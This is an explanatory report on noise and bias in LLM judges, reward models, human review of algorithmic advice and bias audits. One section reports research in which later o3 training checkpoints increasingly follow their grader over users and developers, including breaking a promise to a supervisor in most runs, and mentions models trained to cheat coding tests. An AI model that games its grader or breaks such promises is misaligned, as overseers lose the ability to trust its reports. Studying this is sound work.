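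The people who found these errors usually had information that the system didn't use. Researchers had patients' medical records, teachers knew their students or could read their essays, and welfare recipients knew when they had worked. Errors also came to light faster when the people affected could see them. English students could compare their grades with what they and their teachers expected, but a patient who missed out on extra care couldn't know that healthier people had been selected.

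Errors sometimes continued after they were found. Tribunals could reject income averaging in individual appeals while the government kept using it for everyone else. In England, by contrast, errors affecting a whole year group became public at once, and the government faced immediate pressure to act.

These cases don't show how often automated systems fail, because errors are more likely to become public when they are large, easy to explain or visible to many people at once. A system that is slightly unfair to people who never see their scores may go unnoticed for years, and one that works well is unlikely to make the news.

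## Do language models used as judges trade noise for bias?

Language models used as judges mostly do trade noise for bias. A model that scores the same answer twice usually gives similar scores, and developers can make its scores more consistent by turning off most of its randomness. But different models apply different standards and also share many errors, so neither rerunning one judge nor adding more judges removes all the bias. The risk grows when developers use the scores to train another model, because that model can learn to produce whatever the judge overrates.

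### How an LLM judge scores work

An LLM judge reads a prompt that contains marking instructions, a question and an answer. In pointwise judging, it gives the answer a score, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise judging, it reads two answers and picks the better one, and sometimes it can also declare a tie. If the question has a known correct answer, the prompt can include it, and the judge only has to decide whether the answer being marked matches it. A program then extracts the score or choice from the judge's reply.

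Developers use LLM judges because human annotation is expensive, slow and hard to reproduce (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, 2026). The number of judgments can also be very large. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues tested 18 models on simple questions and used another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to compare 58,752 answers with the correct ones. A second model reviewed the answers marked wrong and flagged only about 3% of them as possibly right. It did not review the answers marked right, so this check could not show whether the judge was too lenient. Rating an essay or choosing between two good answers is harder, because the judge has no correct answer to compare them with.

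### Is an LLM judge free of noise?

Language models usually write by choosing each word at random from several likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely word. At higher settings, a model used as a judge can give different scores to the same answer, which is a form of occasion noise.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured this inconsistency with 29 questions, each with two competing answers. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times and scored each answer 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair went against its own majority verdict. The median was lower, at 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but for 28% of questions, more than a fifth of the verdicts went against the majority.

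Two runs disagree more often than one might expect from these percentages. If a judge picks one answer 80% of the time and the other 20%, two runs will disagree in 2 × .8 × .2 = 32% of cases.

When the judges scored answers separately, 44.7% of the variance in scores arose within the same question. This share depends heavily on which answers are scored. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so their quality varied little. The noise had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, or a variance of 0.36. If the answers' quality had varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, the same noise would have made up only 0.36 / (0.36 + 4), or 8%, of the variance.

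Setting the temperature to zero cut the share of minority verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan suspects that the rest came from small differences in how the provider's computers process each request. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning also altered the majority verdict in 5 of 20 comparisons. An organisation that always uses one wording will never see this variation, but its verdicts will still depend on the wording it happened to choose.

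Taking a majority vote over repeated runs makes the judge more consistent. The majority of 11 runs matched the majority of all 50 about 95% of the time, compared with 87% for a single run. However, the majority of 50 runs is only the judge's usual verdict, so matching it more often doesn't necessarily make the judge more accurate.

Both judges in this experiment are small, older models. Kelly and colleagues tested the newest models, but on answering questions rather than judging. Their benchmark has 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but they got all four variants right on four tries each only 86% of the time.

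Much of that drop comes from errors that a model repeats. A model that is wrong 3% of the time would get all 16 right in 61% of groups (.97¹⁶) if every try were independent. If it instead failed the same 3% of prompts every time, and those prompts were scattered at random among the groups, the figure would be 89% (.97⁴). The observed 86% is much closer to the second figure.

The results for the strongest and weakest of the 18 models show how the mix of errors changes:

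| In four tries at a prompt | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 97.5% | 52.6% |
| Sometimes right | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Never right | 2.1% | 16.4% |

GPT-6.2 Astra makes far fewer errors of both kinds, but nearly all its remaining errors are consistent, so running it again would reveal very few of them. A judge built on the same model could be noisier, because comparing two essays involves more uncertainty than counting mugs. The prompts are also unusual because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one model had already failed.

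### Differences between judges

Switching to a different judge model often changes the scores more than rerunning the same judge. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues had five models answer 80 questions ten times each. All five then scored every answer, including their own, from 1 to 10. The table breaks down the variance in the scores for GPT-5.2's answers.

| Source of variation | Variance of one score | Variance of an average over 80 questions |
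|---|---|---|
| Which question | 0.634 | 0.008 |
| Differences between repeated answers | 0.076 | 0.001 |
| Which judge | 0.339 | 0.339 |
| Everything else | 0.564 | 0.007 |
| Share due to the judge | 21% | 96% |

Averaging a model's scores over 80 questions divides the other variances by 80 but leaves the judge's variance unchanged, because the same judge marks every question. Consistent errors built up in the insurer's reserves for the same reason. For each of the five models, the choice of judge accounted for more than 94% of the variance in the average score.

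These differences affect the ranking because they vary from model to model. Llama scored Gemini's answers only 0.3 points higher than Claude did, but scored Qwen's answers 2.4 points higher. Three different models ranked first, depending on the judge. On a second benchmark, which tests mental health support against detailed criteria, four of the five judges ranked the models in the same order. Zhu and colleagues suggest that specific criteria reduce the influence of a judge's preferences in style.

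They recommend having the judges take turns, so that each marks an equal share of every model's work and their differences cancel in the average. In simulations with five judgments per question, a single judge picked a different winner from the full panel 51% of the time. Taking turns reduced this to 20%. The method can't remove a bias that all the judges share, because it measures how high each judge scores relative to the panel's average. If all five overrate confident answers by one point, the calculation will show no bias.

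*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared variation between judges with variation within one judge. GPT-4o Mini scored the same work ten times, then three models from different companies scored 200 samples on each of several measures. The standard deviation between judges was two to four times the standard deviation within one judge. The error equation uses variance, which was roughly 5 to 17 times as large between judges as within one.

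Some of this variation arises because the judges apply different rules. On faithfulness, which measures whether an answer sticks to its source, GPT-4o Mini gave the lowest score to 90% of the samples. It marked answers down unless the source explicitly stated a causal link, while Llama 3.3 accepted reasonable inferences. A government office might well prefer the stricter rule. But the judges also ranked the samples differently, so shifting the lenient judges' scores by a constant would not have made the judges agree.

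People disagree with each other about as much on tasks like these. Dalerci and colleagues cite typical agreement between human annotators of 0.4 to 0.7, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and their three models scored between 0.42 and 0.68. So LLM judges as a group are not clearly less noisy than people. Most of the reduction in noise comes from giving all the work to one model, which is rarely possible with one person, and that model's standards then apply to every answer.

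### Position, length and self-preference

A judge that compares two answers may favour one because of where it appears in the prompt. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested eight judges by reversing the order of the answers. The weakest, Qwen3-1.7B, changed 32% of its verdicts, and the stronger MiniMax models changed 12% to 15%. More accurate judges generally had less position bias, but these results don't suggest that it disappears.

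Position bias is fairly easy to deal with. Developers can randomise the order of the answers, which turns the bias into noise that averages out over many comparisons. They can also run each comparison in both orders and count a split verdict as a tie. This is one of the few cases where deliberately adding variation does almost no harm, because the order contains no information about quality.

Bias towards longer answers is harder to measure, because a longer answer may be better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* avoided that problem by padding answers with harmless filler. Its measure of bias towards the padded answers was .547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about .13 for the MiniMax models.

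Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had three LLM judges rate the wordiness of 2,500 answers from 25 models and had 151 people rate a sample of them. Across the 25 models, the judges' average ratings correlated at .87 with the number of words per answer, while the people's correlated at .44.

Noise in the human ratings could explain much of this difference, even though it looks like a strong length bias. The ratings' estimated reliability was only .31, and random error weakens correlations. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the reliability, which gives .44 / √.31, or about .79. That estimate is rough because there were only 25 models. Wordiness ratings should also rise somewhat with length. They are biased only if the judge marks down a long answer to a question that needed one,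 and we can't tell from these correlations whether that happened.

Evidence that models favour their own work is mixed. In Zhu and colleagues' main test, Qwen ranked itself joint first, while the other four judges ranked it last. However, Qwen gave all five models nearly the same score, between 7.87 and 8.02, so it may have been unable to tell good answers from bad ones. On the mental health benchmark, it ranked itself last. Dalerci and colleagues found no significant self-preference in their three judges after allowing for the quality of the work.

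Researchers can also confuse self-preference with position bias. GPT-4o-mini favoured the answer labelled A on 21 of Yagubyan's 29 questions, which he reports as a preference for the first position. But GPT-4o-mini had written all the A answers, so it might have been favouring its own answers, as he acknowledges.

Some biases affect only one kind of text. Ryu and colleagues asked four models whether short passages supported a stereotyped conclusion about one of two people, then added typos or slang to the passages or removed punctuation. With realistic amounts of these changes, the least robust judge, Llama-3.1-8B, changed 4% to 12% of its verdicts, and GPT-5.4 changed about 2%.

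Verdicts changed from neutral to biased far more often than the reverse. The ratio was 120 to 1 in the most extreme case and smaller for more robust judges. A website that used a fragile judge to look for prejudice would therefore find too much of it among people who type carelessly. This bias is conditional, so a test on carefully edited text would miss it.

### Why a panel keeps errors that its members share

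The formula given earlier for correlated errors implies that a panel of models is useful only to the extent that its members' errors differ. One sign of shared error is choosing the same wrong answer. When a question has three wrong options, two models that choose among them at random will match a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared hundreds of models and found much more agreement than chance. According to Kohli, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on some benchmarks. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models. Replacing weak judges with stronger ones may therefore reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones more alike.

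*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even higher rate on legal questions, where models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote could not identify which one. The vote did worse than the best single model, as it also did in two of Kohli's three tests with nine judges:

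| Test | Models | Majority vote right | Best single model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences, first set | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Relation between two sentences, second set | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the panels, because an organisation can't identify the best single model without knowing the right answers to at least a sample of questions. Using a panel keeps it from relying on the worst model alone.

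Panels can also outperform all their members, as one did in *SynthAVE* (2026), which used LLM judges to check product labels for online shops. The panel combined 21 set-ups made from different models and prompts, and it succeeded even though their errors were so similar that it was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges. Errors had an average correlation of .53 between set-ups from the same family of models and .34 between families, so a new family added more to the panel than a new prompt did.

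Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent errors, though. In Kohli's panel, the two judges with the most similar errors were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of .60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the panel's average error correlation from .39 to .46. Giving more weight to the better judges recovered little of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

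Very large panels have the same problem. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* found that 32 judges were worth about two independent votes when it counted only whether each judge was right or wrong. In panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the most accurate judges with less accurate ones whose errors were less similar raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

Shared errors also make disagreement between judges a less reliable warning of mistakes. Kohli's nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of these. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The models may not show doubt either. In an exploratory test of only 12 questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models were highly confident in the wrong answers they shared.

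Checking one model's output against another's can therefore give false reassurance. Contreras asked 25 models to describe their own behaviour in a questionnaire. On responsiveness (how well a model adapts to and engages with users), the self-descriptions correlated at .53 with LLM judges' ratings of the models' actual answers but at only .18 with people's ratings. A developer who relied on the LLM judges would have thought the questionnaire worked reasonably well. The difference between the correlations was barely statistically significant, so the comparison needs repeating with more models.

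### Reward models and errors that become targets

A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers during training. To build one, developers usually ask people to compare pairs of answers, then fit a model that predicts which answer people would choose. They then adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

A reward model is, in effect, a bootstrapping model of its human raters. Like the formula fitted to Boyd's insurance quotes, it removes the raters' inconsistency but can keep any bias they share that is linked to a feature of the answers, such as length.

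Suppose every 100 words of padding makes an answer 0.1 points worse, but raters overrate padded answers by 0.3 points per 100 words. The reward model will then add 0.2 points for each 100 words. If training leads the language model to add 500 words of padding, its reward will rise by 1 point while the quality of its answers falls by 0.5.

The raters would also have encouraged padding, since they have the same average bias. Their noise would only have slowed the model's learning, because an occasional generous score doesn't depend on any feature of the answer that the model could learn to repeat. The reward model gives the biased score every time and costs little to run.

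Training the language model also makes the reward model's bias matter more than it did when the developers fitted the reward model. Training adjusts the language model to score higher, so answers that the reward model overrates become more common. A reward model that was accurate on ordinary answers may be much less accurate on these.

Human ratings can contain shared biases that have nothing to do with the answers. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people work with language models described as better than, worse than or the same as they really were. Before starting, people who read an exaggerated description rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 among those who read an unfavourable one. After three tasks the gap was smaller but remained, although the descriptions had not affected the quality of the work.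 A reward model fitted to such ratings could learn to favour whatever distinguishes a well-advertised model's answers. The experiment didn't test this, and raters who compare unlabelled answers should be less vulnerable to this bias.

Training can also make a model more responsive to what it believes its grader rewards. This is hard to detect because a model that does what its users want and a model that only does what its grader rewards behave identically whenever the grader rewards what users want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by giving copies of the same model opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards.

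The researchers trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents stating, for example, that an automated grader rewards double quotation marks in computer code while users prefer single ones. They trained another copy on documents stating the reverse, then had both copies write code. If each copy tends to use the marks that the grader rewards in that copy's documents, the model is following the grader over the users. They chose trivial matters of style so that neither option was better in itself.

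They first tried the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right target in most tests, but a model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one training run. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more strongly, whether the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The models' choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

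In a second experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| What the documents said | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task; OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty; OpenAI's leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

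The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A model this sensitive to its grader could learn the grader's mistakes as readily as its correct judgments, even if it had information about what its developers wanted.

Højmark and colleagues also tested models that others had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one of the style choices, a cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted 86 percentage points towards the grader's preference, compared with 33 for the original. The increase was much smaller in Kimi K2.5, from 2 to 15 points.

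The o3 results come from a single training run, and the versions tested had received no safety training. The rise was uncertain in two of the four main coding tests. In the promise experiment, both sets of documents made the early version break fewer promises than before, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general. The documents may therefore have changed more than the model's beliefs about the grader.

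The grader in the documents was an automated program that scores code, not a reward model fitted to human ratings. The study therefore supports one step of the argument, that training can make a model follow its grader over the people it is meant to serve. It doesn't show how often reward models learn the biases of human raters and training then optimizes for those biases.

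## Does human review correct a consistent bias?

Human review corrects a consistent bias only if the reviewer can tell where the algorithm is wrong, and in most experiments people can't. They tend to move towards its advice whether or not it is right. Some professionals do better, usually because they have information about the case that the algorithm lacks.

Suppose the insurer shows its claims adjusters the algorithm's estimate, and they move a fraction w of the way towards it:

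final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × algorithm's estimate

The final bias is an average of the two biases with the same weights, and the adjusters' noise shrinks to 1 − w of its original size. In the earlier example, the adjusters were 2 too low on average with noise of 10 (in thousands of dollars), and the algorithm was always 6 too low. If the adjusters move halfway toward the algorithm's estimate, their bias rises to 4 and their noise falls to 5. Their mean squared error is then 41, far better than the 104 they had on their own but slightly worse than the algorithm's 36. If they move 80% of the way, the error falls to 31, which is lower than both.

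Advice can therefore help even when people follow it mechanically, but it still passes on part of its bias. The insurer's other algorithm was right for 95% of claims and 40 too low for the rest. Adjusters who always moved halfway towards its estimate would be 21 too low on that 5%, compared with 2 working alone. They would have to ignore the advice on those claims to protect the claimants.

### Advice makes people agree

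Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024) tested in *(De)Noise* whether advice reduces disagreement between people. They asked 643 people to estimate the prices of the same 30 New York apartments and then review their estimates. People who were shown a simple formula's estimates during the review changed 67% of their own, compared with 29% for people who reviewed theirs unaided.

On average, the advice brought people's estimates about $122,000 closer to the group's average and $105,000 closer to the actual price. Review without the advice had no significant effect on either. Accuracy improved because the formula was good, with an average error of about $143,000. The experiment didn't test biased advice, which might have made people agree just as closely on the wrong prices.

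Another group reviewed pairs of apartments that they had ranked differently from most people. The review brought estimates about $26,000 closer together and made them $33,000 more accurate, without using any data on actual prices. But it steers people towards the majority's view, so it can't correct an error that most people share.

### Can people tell when the advice is wrong?

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited 1,156 people online to predict whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again before trial, and 732 to predict whether borrowers would default. Each person estimated the chance, as a percentage, in 40 real cases with known outcomes. A prediction's score was 1 minus the square of its difference from the outcome, so a perfect score is 1.

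| | Bail | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | .750 | .757 |
| People shown the algorithm's prediction | .774 | .802 |
| People who predicted first, then saw it and predicted again | .782 | .813 |
| Algorithm alone | .803 | .823 |

People did better with the algorithm's advice than without it, but still worse than the algorithm alone. More confident people were no more accurate, and people's ratings of the algorithm didn't rise with its accuracy on the cases they had seen. Green and Chen tried five ways of presenting the advice in each of two settings. When the algorithm's predictions were better, people relied on it more in only one of the ten combinations and less in three.

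Reviewers also added a bias of their own. When the algorithm rated a defendant as riskier than people working alone did, people who saw its prediction moved 50% of the way towards it for Black defendants and 12% for white defendants.

The participants were not judges or loan officers, and they had little chance of catching the algorithm's mistakes because they saw the same facts it used, plus the defendant's race and gender in the bail cases. A reviewer with no extra information can only weigh the same facts differently, and people generally do this less well than formulas.

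Expert reviewers don't always correct an algorithm's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they thought came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct readings from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The suggestions' error rate was artificially high, but the radiologists could check each suggestion against the image.

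### When overriding helps

An organisation might take frequent overrides as proof that its reviewers are thinking for themselves. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, reports that judges in one trial followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. That figure alone doesn't show whether the other 30% of decisions were improvements. If an algorithm is wrong in a share e of yes-or-no cases, and reviewers override wrong advice with probability h and right advice with probability f, then:

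error rate after review = e × (1 − h) + (1 − e) × f

If the algorithm is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, reviewers who override 30% of its advice at random will fix 30 mistakes and make 270 new ones. To reduce the total number of mistakes, they have to override wrong advice at more than nine times the rate they override right advice, because the algorithm is right nine times as often as it is wrong.

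In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) found that most bail judges in a large American city failed a similar test. The judges see an algorithm's recommendation and can reject it. The researchers compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. They had to estimate outcomes for jailed defendants, which they did using the near-random assignment of cases to judges.

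Overrides made 90% of the judges less accurate than the algorithm. In the 2023 working paper, Angelova and colleagues estimate that overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm, apparently by making good use of information it lacked. In a survey, these judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the others put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime. Allowing only the better judges to override the algorithm would therefore make sense, but a court would need outcome data to identify them, because they had about the same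 experience as their colleagues and overrode the algorithm about as often.

Field evidence from other settings is mixed. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), Lee, Alvero and colleagues describe a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues in which child welfare workers were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They also cite Sele and Chugunova, who found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to correct its least accurate recommendations.

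Lee and colleagues' experiment covered 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They built two models with similar accuracy and showed admissions officers a score from one of them, chosen at random for each application. Over 70% of applicants fell in a different tenth of the ranking under one model than under the other, but a higher score did not noticeably raise an applicant's chance of admission.

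These officers seem to have been unaffected by arbitrary differences between the models. But both models used the same kinds of facts and learned from similar past admissions, so they probably shared most of their biases. Random assignment between them could not show whether officers would correct a bias that affected both scores. And if officers hardly respond to a score, the score can't do much to reduce disagreement among them either.

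### Biased advice in hiring

Two experiments gave people advice with a known bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose three of five applicants to interview for various jobs. Without advice, or with even-handed advice, they chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates, so they showed no measurable racial bias of their own. When a simulated AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases.

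*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Some saw recommendations from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others from one that favoured men and Germans. The second group followed the AI's advice as readily as the first, even though the researchers had told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

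Neither group followed the advice very closely. Even so, professionals working alone favoured women, while those with the discriminatory AI favoured men. Low reliance on advice does not prevent bias if the advice always favours the same group. The professionals had a reason to accept the advice, since they earned more when the people they chose performed well, and most of them would have earned more by following either AI than they did from their own choices.

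*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) is more encouraging. It found that recruiters on a real recruitment platform produced lists of candidates that were fairer by gender than the AI's own lists, and that more deliberation made the results fairer. These recruiters could search the CV database themselves, so unlike someone who only approves or rejects the AI's list, they could find candidates the AI had overlooked.

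### Would noisier advice do less harm?

If people absorb the bias in consistent advice, noisy advice might do less damage. Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied (2025), in *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making*, explored this with a computer simulation that used no data on human decisions. Four decision-makers, who could be police officers on patrol, wander at random among 1,000 residents, of whom 900 are "bad" and should be detained. On meeting a resident, an officer starts with a belief z, between 0 and 1, that this person is bad. Advice then changes the belief:

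new belief = z^β + ε

The officer detains the resident if the new belief is at least .5. The advice has a bias β, which favours detention when below 1 and release when above 1. The noise ε is a random number between −c and c, and c is zero for an algorithm. Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied ran the simulation 50 times for each combination of nine levels of bias and three levels of noise.

Noisy advice softened the effect of bias, bringing the number of detentions closer to the number under neutral advice. The rule itself shows why. If starting beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and all values of ε are equally likely, the share of encounters that end in detention is:

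| Bias of the advice | No noise | Most noise (c = .5) |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly for detention (β = .25) | 94% | 80% |
| For detention (β = .5) | 75% | 67% |
| Neutral (β = 1) | 50% | 50% |
| For release (β = 2) | 29% | 33% |

Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied say that noise makes people revert to their prior beliefs. A simpler explanation is that noise makes decisions more random, which pulls the detention rate towards 50%. In their other simulations, noise also moved the results of officers who began with aggressive or hesitant beliefs towards those of officers who began uncertain, and so away from their own priors.

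The benefit also depends on which errors matter. The officers' starting beliefs are unrelated to who is bad, so noise changes how many people they detain but not how well they choose them. With β at .5, noise reduces wrongful detentions only by reducing all detentions. Because 90% of residents should be detained, detaining fewer raises the share of wrong decisions from 30% to 37%. With β at 2, noise lowers that share from 67% to 63%.

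Noiseless advice did not make the total number of detentions vary less from run to run. Chance encounters caused most of that variation, and the noise in individual decisions largely cancelled out over many encounters. Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied conclude that noise audits may be less useful than their supporters think. But a noise audit measures how much judgments of the same case differ, and totals can't show that. The asylum judges' grant rates have the same limitation.

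The officers also never learn whether the advice was right, and each run has only one adviser. Real people might learn to discount a biased adviser or ignore an erratic one. The simulation therefore only weakly supports the paper's recommendation to use noisier human advice when an organisation can't test an algorithm properly.

### Which kind of review can catch a confident error?

Many organisations save time by having people review only the cases in which the algorithm reports low confidence. This can work well for borderline cases, but a confident error never reaches a reviewer. If the insurer's algorithm is 40 too low for some claims because its designers left out a type of injury, the confidence it reports for them will be no lower than for ordinary claims, because nothing in its data distinguishes the two.

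Having a person review every case after seeing the advice at least gives them a chance to notice an error. This works best when they can check the advice against something else. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026), cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of a language model's responses. In the trial, they usually caught such errors, and working with the model led to fewer errors overall. One fabrication was a heart abnormality that the scan report did not explicitly mention, and a doctor could check this by reading the report.

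The format of a model's answer also affects how often reviewers follow its errors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), physicians followed a wrong diagnosis 25% to 31% of the time when the model gave its standard answer. When it gave a list of possible diagnoses, they followed a wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time.

People are most likely to catch a confident error if they judge each case before seeing the algorithm's advice, because the advice can't influence a judgment they have already recorded. Suppose the adjusters do this, and the insurer sends a claim to a second adjuster whenever the first one's estimate is more than 20 above the algorithm's. If the adjusters' errors follow a bell curve, this would flag about 48 of the 50 badly underestimated claims in every 1,000, along with about 13 of the other 950. Disagreement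 draws attention to the error, as it does with Norway's paired radiologists.

The insurer has to keep the first estimates for this to work. Participants in Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' study also made their own estimates first, then changed most of them when they saw the advice. If the insurer stored only the revised figures, it would lose many of the useful disagreements.

Green and Chen's results support this order, since people who made their own prediction before seeing the algorithm's were the most accurate. People who saw the algorithm's prediction straight away rated Black defendants 2.3 percentage points higher than white ones, relative to the algorithm's predictions, and predicting first cut this gap to 0.6 points. But predicting first didn't make people better at recognising when the algorithm was wrong.

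Their first predictions also did not stay fully independent of the algorithm. In the bail cases, these predictions scored .772, compared with .750 for people who never saw the algorithm, apparently because people learned from its advice on earlier cases. This helped because the algorithm was reasonably accurate, but reviewers who work with a biased one for months might learn its bias in the same way. The insurer could guard against this by using some adjusters who never see the algorithm's estimates, but they would still miss the error if their training had taught them to overlook the same injury.

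## Which tests reveal a consistent bias before a system is used?

A test can reveal a consistent bias only if it compares the system's answers with something that doesn't share the bias. That could be the real outcome of each case, a careful expert judgment, or the system's answer to a copy of the case with one irrelevant detail changed. An organisation can make all these comparisons with recorded or invented cases before the system affects anyone.

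### Checks that a biased system can pass

Rerunning a system measures only its noise, so it can't reveal a consistent bias. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had 14 language models screen invented job applicants at temperature zero, so a second run would have given nearly the same answers. Yet the oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, approved applicants with typically white names 2.12 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants with typically Black names.

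Comparing similar systems can also fail to reveal a bias they share. The other 13 models, from eight companies, all leaned slightly towards Black names, although in four cases the gap was small enough to be due to chance. An employer who compared two of these models would have seen that they mostly agreed.

How well a scoring system agrees with noisy human raters depends heavily on which raters are used. *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems* (Loukina, Madnani and colleagues, 2020) simulated 10,000 test answers, 200 human raters and several scoring systems. One system's scores correlated at .69 with the average of two raters who tended to disagree, and at .86 with the average of two who tended to agree. Testing programmes often require a correlation of at least .70, according to *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*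 (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023). So the same system could pass or fail depending on who marked the sample. A system that copies a rater's bias will also agree with that rater better than an unbiased system does.

### Scoring people and the system against outcomes

The most direct test is a noise audit with the right answers added. An insurer could run one on its claims estimates in four steps:

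1. Take a random sample of settled claims and remove the final cost from each file.
2. Have several adjusters estimate every claim independently, and give them some of the files again weeks later.
3. Run the algorithm on the same files, more than once if its answers vary.
4. Report bias and noise separately for the people and for the algorithm, and break the bias down by kind of claim.

Luck affects what a claim finally costs, so even a perfect estimate will miss most individual outcomes. Luck adds about the same amount to everyone's squared error, so the comparison stays fair, but the insurer has to average over many claims to detect a bias. If the standard deviation in costs due to luck is $20,000, a bias of $6,000 is twice its standard error after about 45 claims. If the bias affects only an injury that makes up 5% of claims, the insurer needs a random sample of about 900 claims to include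 45 with that injury.

The insurer should choose its measures before seeing any results, or it may settle on whichever one makes the algorithm look best. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) tested a language model's scores for research manuscripts against the decisions to accept or reject them. The researchers fixed their hypotheses, main measure and low-score threshold before matching any score to an outcome, and analysed variation between runs separately.

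That study also shows the weakness of this design, which is that the criterion may not be independent. If reviewers and the model both undervalue unfashionable topics, their shared bias will look like accuracy. The insurer has a similar problem if adjusters' estimates influenced the settlements. Selective labels also leave some cases with no outcome.

### Correcting for noisy raters

An essay has no later outcome to check its score against, so researchers usually compare a scoring program with human raters. They can allow for the raters' noise by estimating how well the program predicts an essay's true score, meaning the average it would get from infinitely many raters. Nobody can observe this average, but two independent ratings of each essay are enough to estimate how much single ratings vary around it.

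The first step is to calculate the raters' error variance, which is half the average squared difference between the two ratings. Subtracting it from the variance of single human scores leaves the variance of true scores. Subtracting it from the program's mean squared difference from single human scores leaves the program's error against true scores. Then:

PRMSE = 1 − (program's mean squared error against true scores) / (variance of true scores)

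PRMSE stands for proportional reduction in mean squared error. It is 1 for a perfect program and 0 for one that does no better than giving every essay the average score.

Suppose the squared difference between two raters' scores averages 0.50, so each rater's error variance is half that, 0.25. If single human scores have a variance of 0.80, subtracting 0.25 leaves a true-score variance of 0.55. If the program's mean squared difference from a single rater is 0.36, the same subtraction leaves an error of 0.11 against true scores, and PRMSE is 1 − 0.11/0.55 = .80. Without the correction, the result is 1 − 0.36/0.80 = .55, because the raters' noise is counted as the program's error.

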